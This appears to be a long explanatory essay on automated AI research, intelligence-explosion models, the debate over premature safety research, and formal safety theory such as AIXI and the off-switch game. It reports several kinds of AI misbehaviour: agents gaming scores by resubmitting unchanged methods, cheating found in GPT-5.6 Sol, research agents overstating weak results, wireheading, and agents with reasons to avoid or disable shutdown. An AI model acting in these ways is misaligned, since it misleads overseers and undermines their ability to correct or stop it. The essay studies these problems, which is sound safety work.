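Developers would not need to know what current methods lack if they could build AI systems to find out for them. A company taking this indirect route to human-level AI would automate AI research and leave problems such as continual learning and long-range planning to the automated researchers. OpenAI has set dates for doing this. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported at the time.

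Genewein and colleagues list new paradigms and recursive improvement as separate routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The indirect proposal combines the two routes and starts earlier, with systems still below human level.

For AI systems to find the path to human-level AI, research has to break down into tasks that machines can do, including choosing what to study. A person or program has to be able to tell good results from bad ones. Once ideas are easy to produce, experiments and computing power must not become the limit on progress. People who expect this route to succeed within a few years usually also assume that each improvement in AI will speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, though a system could find a missing idea without this acceleration.

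### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how much the agents run, including time spent on dead ends. The agents' success rates on real tasks are more informative, and they have risen this year. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

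Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The index relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper has 22 authors, including Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

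If AI finished that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law: the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is already happening at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

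Surveys of staff give larger numbers. Anthropic employees reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider that figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic did not conclude that its overall progress had doubled in pace, and estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers' own work about five times as fast. If the fourfold figure were right, Anthropic would be close to doubling its pace by Redwood's estimate, but still very far from it by Anthropic's own.

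### Research without an answer key

The companies' figures mostly describe well-defined tasks, whereas finding a missing idea is open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended work directly, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, more credit for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

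They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they had more than half of the model budget left at the end.

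The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, as instructed. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. In these two cases, AI could often recognise poor research but could not work out what to do instead.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but the test predates GPT-6 Astra. Some evidence also suggests AI systems' research judgement is improving. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

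Supporters of automated research can also point to an AI-written paper that passed peer review at a workshop. The AI system's developers submitted three papers, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

### Experiments as the limit

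Using AI systems as researchers would not reduce the computing power that experiments need. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day. If expert-level models needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. These AI researchers would have to share chips with their experiments. In 2024, OpenAI already used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

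How much AI systems can help find the path depends on whether small experiments can identify good ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosive acceleration. Scaling laws show that researchers can sometimes extrapolate from small runs. But the transformer, the design behind LLMs, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. An automated researcher that screened thousands of new designs in small experiments might have discarded the transformer. The same could happen to whatever idea is missing now, so checking a candidate may be harder than proposing one.

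### When a feedback loop sustains itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. Better AI speeds up research, but further improvements also get harder to find, and the result depends on which effect is larger. They express the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers, which can be written as

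G = a × b × c.

Here b is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index. Research effort combines people, AI agents and experiments. The number a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings, and c is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). A one-point gain in capability eventually brings G more points, which bring another G² points, and so on.

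Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so a is about 1. Based on comparisons of models trained with different amounts of compute, c is about 6.5. G therefore reaches 1 when b is about 0.15, which means that one extra index point makes research about 15% more productive.

| Research gain per index point | Successive gains from one initial point | Result |
|---|---|---|
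| 9% | 1, 0.56, 0.31, 0.18 … | Fades, after about 2.3 points in total |
| About 15% | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Threshold |
| 20% | 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 … | Grows without further help |

The 9% figure is their rough estimate for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold rise in productivity over those 16 points works out at 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. The staff's fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was probably weaker still. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each extra point is increasing, so the latest points may be worth more.

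All this depends on b, the number researchers know least about. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, points out that current evaluations don't show how an improvement in AI research ability affects the productivity of later development. A company could measure this by randomly assigning teams an older or a newer model and comparing their progress.

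Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI does all the research and its research labour grows in proportion to the quality of its software, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As A grows, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Estimates from historical data in three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, A improves 512-fold, or nine doublings, in about 17 months, and progress by then is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If each doubling instead took 31% longer than the last, the same improvement would take over 12 years.

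The historical data can't reliably distinguish between these cases. For two of the three areas, the 90% intervals extend below the threshold. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the prediction stage of training, which would strengthen the loop.

The fast case also can't continue indefinitely, because taken literally it implies infinitely many doublings in 19 months. Its ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while large training runs can now take three months or more. Developers could improve one model repeatedly without retraining it from the start, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to eventually bend the curve into an S shape, but they can't predict at what point.

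A strong feedback loop might still not produce the missing idea. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI could accelerate its own progress on narrow tasks without getting much better at anything else. But they also describe how narrow work could lead to broader gains, if an AI system trying only to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns efficiently from few examples and keeps learning in use. Such an algorithm would be close to what Sutskever and Karpathy say is missing.

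### Automated alignment researchers

If AI can do AI research, it can also do safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in documents or tool output
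- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program measured how far the method had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on three to five benchmarks. It combined the results as a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark to score above zero. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

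The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

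Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct contest. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them. The agents learned from every attempt, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, a selection that favours lucky scores. The researchers supplied only about four ideas per failure, and they may not have been the strongest in the field. The experiment does show that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to the researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should design the tests,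 let agents find promising methods, and then refine the best ones.

The agents mostly worked with known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. Starting them from a human idea made no difference on average, though all the agents had read the same survey of human research. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best.

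All of this depended on having a benchmark for each failure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark yet, and one that appears only after days of independent work would be slow to test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment research may improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

### The time between discovery and use

A path found by machines could leave safety researchers very little time to study it. After chemists discovered fission, physicists needed almost four years to build a reactor, partly because they had to purify tonnes of material. A new training algorithm is software, so a company could use it in its own research almost immediately. People outside the company might not hear of the algorithm until it had already helped produce a successor.

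At ten times today's pace, as in the fast case above, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. By the end of a six-month safety study, the systems it examined would be as outdated as five-year-old systems are today. People who no longer did the research themselves might also lack the knowledge to spot a flaw in it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound as systems build their successors. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume that safety work will keep pace.

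Automated safety research could recover some of the lost time, particularly for failures that people had already learned to measure. Progress might also be fast only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, which would give everyone else longer to prepare. But *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds too little evidence to forecast automated AI research and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to prepare ways to limit the pace of that research.

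Slowing down one model may not be enough. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on Astra because of its hacking ability. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, whose increased use made up for about 85% of the drop.

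## The argument that safety research is premature

If a company can deploy a new AI design within weeks of discovering it, safety researchers have to do much of their work beforehand. Many AI researchers have doubted that they can. They argue that a safety method has to fit the system it protects, and nobody knows the design of human-level AI, so methods developed now will probably not fit it. They conclude that the work can wait until someone knows the design.

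People who call safety research premature often accept that the danger is real. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who defended early safety work in 2015, found that few of his readers disputed that human-level AI would come eventually, or that human survival might then depend on its goals. Instead, readers doubted that anyone could do anything useful yet. One analogy in that discussion was that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to lock up their punch cards where German spies couldn't read them.

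Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has compared the problem to the industrial revolution. Someone in 1750 who knew how important industry would become still wouldn't have known how to make the year 2000 go better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once asked how anyone so ignorant of future AI could be confident that their precautions wouldn't backfire. He later became more optimistic and went to work on safety at OpenAI.

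### Overpopulation on Mars

The most famous version comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might die of it in some future century, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

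Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software of 2015 to software that turns evil, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. He did not claim that human-level AI was impossible, and he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, though he didn't know. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he argued that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom when they should have been worrying about jobs lost to AI.

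In the same answer, Ng wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". This undermines the comparison, because someone who can't predict the breakthrough can't know it is centuries away. Ng was right that the field needed new algorithms, but one of the most important, the transformer, appeared in 2017. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious experts now give a median forecast of 2050.

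Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also thought the Mars comparison misleading, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

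Russell thought there were probably decades in which to plan, so his case did not depend on an early arrival date. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, reported that 67.5% of the researchers he had surveyed expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell had given that answer himself, and that the same reasoning would justify dismissing climate change. In a 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell said that the threat "feels quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier.

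The asteroid analogy shows that a distant problem can be urgent, but it doesn't show that early AI safety work is possible. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's orbit, and engineers already know the physics they would need to deflect it. Ng's more interesting claim was that AI researchers had no comparable knowledge to start from.

### Problems that many designs share

Some safety problems arise from a system's objective, regardless of how the system is built. Alexander's clearest example was wireheading. People and animals with electrodes in certain regions of the brain may press a button thousands of times to stimulate those regions and neglect everything else. Similarly, a machine trained to obtain reward might find that the easiest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. Russell's main example is the off switch. A system that pursues a fixed objective has a reason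 to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

Alexander wrote that he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making. He has been right so far, since leading models learn by reinforcement. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is related to wireheading, though milder.

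The history of computer security suggests that some early work can last. In September 1945, the American mathematician Claude Shannon finished a classified report on cryptography. He showed that if a key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, no amount of computing can break the code, so the result still holds for modern computers. But it was little help against most of what people now call hacking, which exploits faulty software and gullible users.

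Recognising a shared problem is much easier than solving it. Another of Alexander's examples was Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. He noted that people had worked on it for 345 years without finding a fully general solution, and took this as a reason to start early. But it is also evidence that an early start may not achieve much.

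### Planning for several designs

Nobody knows which design will succeed, but there are few serious candidates. Apart from brain emulation, nearly all of them use neural networks trained by gradient descent, so research on inspecting trained networks could be useful for more than one of them.

The prematurity argument also holds only if the research is very unlikely to be useful. If present methods have a 40% chance of leading to human-level AI, a safety method that works only for them has a 40% chance of being relevant. Companies routinely fund research with lower odds of success. It would make sense not to do the work if we knew it would be useless, but uncertainty about whether work will be useful is normal in research.

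A list of candidate paths to human-level AI can still omit the one that succeeds. In 2015 a well-informed planner might have listed game-playing agents, symbolic systems and brain emulation, and probably would not have made a text predictor the main candidate. Any plan based on today's list needs to reserve some money and people for a design that nobody has thought of yet.

The argument also depends on how far away human-level AI is. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says that if AI were definitely more than 100 years away and another threat to human existence might arrive within 20, people should obviously work on the other threat. The prematurity argument would succeed in that case, but few people who now make it claim that much certainty.

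### What wrong early work leaves behind

Researchers who spend five years on a safety method that turns out not to fit the AI systems eventually built may still have learned how to state the problem, which tests are easy to cheat, and which promising ideas fail. Learning these things from a small model risks less harm than learning them from one that runs a company's computers.

People who work on safety early also become experienced researchers. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that it would have been very hard in the late 2000s to invent a safety technique that still worked on the models of the 2020s. But if more people had worked on safety in 2009, they argued, there would have been more professors to teach it in 2022. In their view, research communities and datasets survive changes that make particular techniques obsolete.

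If the only lasting benefit of early safety work is the training it gives researchers, they could get that from other difficult research, perhaps with more useful results. This defence therefore holds only if the work teaches something specific to safety, such as how to look for failures that a system's designers would rather not find.

### Waiting for a warning

Waiting is reasonable if extra people can do the work quickly later. A thousand researchers can check a thousand separate examples faster than ten can. But if five experiments each take a year and each depends on the result of the one before, the series takes five years however many people join. A programme with 15 years of such sequential work has to start by 2035 to be ready in 2050.

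Some safety researchers think the dependence goes further. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, argued that developers would have to design AI for safety from the start, as engineers do with autopilot software. Companies now do much of their alignment training after a model has learned to predict text. That works well enough for commercial chatbots, so the claim is too strong for present systems. Researchers still disagree about whether it will be true of systems that can deceive their trainers.

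People who plan to wait also need a signal that it is time to start safety research. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no agreed signal will come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

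Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that would work like a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but people leave when it rings because they know that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish. The impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a sceptic can always say that the task was easier than it looked. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for instance, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought.

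He also wrote that sceptical researchers seemed to be waiting to worry until they could see how to build human-level AI with their current tools, their own work stopped feeling difficult, or a machine impressed them in conversation. But people at the edge of a field always find their work difficult, because employers don't pay them to do what is already easy. And someone who can see how to build the system may have very little time left to make it safe.

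Yudkowsky's historical examples include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. Such stories are famous because the expert was wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that people also say "fifty years" when the answer is fifty, but he argues that the two situations feel the same to the person making the prediction.

Famous AI researchers on a conference panel were once asked to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Models reached about 90% in 2019, apparently just after the two years ended. The forecast was right, but only narrowly, so it doesn't support confident claims about what AI can't do in ten years.

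Katja Grace, who also led the large expert survey, accepts much of this in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) but disputes how much depends on a single alarm. She points out that climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons all prompted considerable caution without any one moment when worry became acceptable. Surveys and public statements can shift opinion gradually, and people could also build alarms on purpose.

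Events since 2017 support parts of both views. Chatbots became impressive in conversation, and later models did very well at ARC Prize's games, yet experts still disagree about how close human-level AI is. Yudkowsky expected that until very shortly before human-level AI arrived, people would be embarrassed to call it even 10 or 15 years away, but some company leaders now openly say one to four years. Either human-level AI is near, or he underestimated how far opinion could move without an alarm.

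Several AI companies have built partial alarms by promising to adopt specific safeguards once a model passes certain tests of dangerous ability. A company can use these alarms to decide when to apply a safeguard, but the safeguard must already have been invented by then. Anyone who wants to postpone safety research should be able to produce a similar schedule that lists what needs doing, how long it will take and what event should start it. Yudkowsky thinks the absence of such schedules shows that most people who recommend waiting haven't planned the wait.

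### How early work can do harm

Early safety work can also make matters worse by unintentionally speeding up capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a method for training AI on human preferences, which they hoped would teach it goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Developers later used the method to make chatbots such as ChatGPT helpful, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into AI. The method is still a basic tool of alignment, and companies might have found something like it anyway, so its net effect on safety is hard to judge.

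Early assumptions can also become rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 17 times as many as Chinchilla's. That measure suited a period when models improved mainly through larger training runs. It doesn't count the computation a model uses to reason at length before answering, which has since become an important source of ability. The European Commission can change the threshold, but companies and officials have already organised their work around it.

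These objections are reasons to be careful about what to publish and what to write into law. They apply only weakly to work that is private, easy to reverse or unlikely to improve a model's abilities.

### Safety work sorted by what it assumes

Safety research projects vary widely in how much they depend on the design of future AI, so the argument that they are premature is strong against some and barely applies to others.

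| What the work assumes | Examples | What would make it much less useful |
|---|---|---|
| No technical design | Training researchers, developing evaluation methods, reporting incidents, making society more resilient | Institutions fail to maintain or use it |
| A goal-directed agent | Theories of shutdown and of tampering with rewards | Human-level AI doesn't behave like an agent with goals |
| Present methods continue | Monitoring an LLM's written reasoning, improving training from human judgement | A different design replaces LLMs |
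| One particular new design | Safeguards for a brain emulation or for a planner with a learned world model | That design fails, or another gets there first |

Safety work that assumes less about how human-level AI will be built is more likely to be relevant, but it does less to make any given system safe. A well-trained researcher can work on any design, though training researchers doesn't itself solve an alignment problem. A safeguard for one design could solve such a problem completely, but it would be useless if nobody used that design. Research on present methods has another advantage, because hundreds of millions of people already use the systems it studies.

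### People, evaluations and incident reports

Of the measures that don't depend on a particular technical design, training people is the slowest. Suppose a field has ten researchers able to supervise others, and each supervisor trains one more every six years. The field then has 20 supervisors after six years and 40 after twelve. A government that first funds the field in the twelfth year can hire people from neighbouring fields, but it can't hire 40 experienced supervisors unless the original ten began training others at the start. Support for officials who understand AI has to begin early for the same reason. But supervisors also pass on their assumptions, so a young field needs people who disagree about the likely design.

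Evaluation methods can outlast the systems they test if they depend only on what a system does. METR's records of how long people take to complete a task don't change when a new model appears, and ARC Prize can compare any system that plays its games with the same human baseline. But individual tests quickly stop being useful, because models master them or find ways to cheat. The methods for writing new tasks, measuring human performance and detecting cheating last longer. Some evaluations also rely on hidden assumptions about the system being tested. For example, a written exam can't test a robot planner that accepts only pictures as goals.

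Aviation offers a working model for incident reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Analysts can use the reports to look for dangerous patterns in any type of aircraft before a crash. AI reporting has begun more modestly. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days. This kind of reporting can include failures that nobody predicted, but it depends on companies noticing and admitting them, and it comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

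### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make resilience the centre of their policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm that nobody managed to prevent. They sort the measures into four groups:

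- protecting institutions that help society absorb shocks of any kind, such as a free press
- building the capacity for technical defences and good policy, through research on risks, expertise in government and openness from developers
- measures that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI stays under human control, such as more competition and the release of open models

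Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the last group of measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Those measures assume something about AI's future, even though they don't specify a technical design. The other three groups are a better answer to the prematurity argument, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can support them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the essay's premise, arguing that AI isn't like earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first, but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct.

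Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in itself. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains their reasoning. An insurer can price a risk from records of past losses, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are a poor basis for drastic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic steps to control superintelligence would do harm if the premise behind them is wrong. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answers a critic who expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields, including cyberattacks and biology, and wants restrictions on what companies can release. They reply that governments can do much more for resilience without such powers, though they admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

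Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sums up preparations for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". That judgement depends on the kind of catastrophe. A hospital with paper records and trained staff can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker used an LLM. Backups and emergency plans are much less useful if an AI system can disable them, or if the harm is permanent.

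## Safety theory that assumes no particular design

Some safety researchers try to prove statements that hold for any capable agent, regardless of its design. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions according to how much it values their likely results. Physics has similarly general theorems. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between, so his limit also applies to jet engines, which were invented more than a century later. A comparable theorem about agents would cover LLMs, planners with a learned world model, and designs that nobody has thought of yet.

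Carnot's limit holds for real engines because they satisfy his assumptions. Theorems about agents usually assume that the agent maximises expected utility: it multiplies the value of each possible result of each action by its probability, adds these up for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The main dispute about this research is whether trained neural networks behave like that.

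### AIXI

The most general ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve driving, because nobody has defined the driving problem exactly. He offered AIXI as a definition of what AI is supposed to do.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ, and its life ends after cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing an action in one line, which can be written as

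aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what varies. In the last sum, q ranges over every computer program that would produce the observations and rewards, given AIXI's actions. AIXI drops any program that contradicts what has happened. It weights each of the others by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit program that fits equally well. This formalizes the maxim that simpler explanations are more likely. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life. It calculates this by averaging over what it might observe and assuming it will choose the best action each time. Genewein and colleagues note that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, although another agent may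 do better in a particular environment.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter described AIXI as computable in a weaker sense, meaning that a procedure's successive guesses eventually settle on the right action, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the usual version with an unlimited lifetime is not computable even in this sense, though a version that accepts actions very close to the best is. Hutter also designed a limited version, AIXItl, which outperforms any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. But AIXItl needs about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle. For l = 1,000, the length of 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹.

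Because AIXI's behaviour follows from a formula, safety researchers can use it to try to prove what a pure reward maximiser would do. Hutter's questions include whether AIXI would threaten its teacher to get more reward, copy itself or tamper with its own reward signal. He thought tampering unlikely, because an agent that drugged itself in this way would soon die and lose its future reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a mathematical argument in 2011 that a reward maximiser able to alter its own inputs would do so, a behaviour known as wireheading.

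AIXI also makes assumptions that don't hold for real AI systems. In Hutter's model, the agent and its environment are separate machines, and neither can access the other's working memory. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that someone will rewrite the computer it runs on. Real AI systems run on hardware inside the world they act on, and researchers call the study of such systems embedded agency. A program's length also depends on the programming language. In another 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter showed that with a badly chosen language, AIXI may stick to almost any fixed behaviour because it expects to lose all future reward if it tries anything else.

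### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) uses a much simpler model to study shutdown. A robot can take an action at once, bypassing human control; switch itself off; or defer, which means proposing the action and letting a person allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

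Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never makes a mistake, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 over acting at once by keeping its off switch working, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

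Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The same calculation for robots that are more confident gives these results:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring beats acting if the person errs less than |
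|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

In this example, the robot should defer only if the chance that the person is wrong is lower than the chance that the action is bad. The game shows that an agent can have a reason to accept shutdown without any special rule about off switches, but that this reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. People sometimes want less deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers can't keep the robot deferential by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless.

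The result assumes that the robot already aims at the person's good, which is a large part of what alignment research is trying to achieve. It also assumes that the person's choices reflect their interests and that the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

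*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about their preferences. But uncertainty isn't enough if the robot's list of possible preferences omits the true ones. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which a programmer's error in describing the possible preferences removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command, even though the off switch exists partly to guard against such errors.

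### Corrigibility

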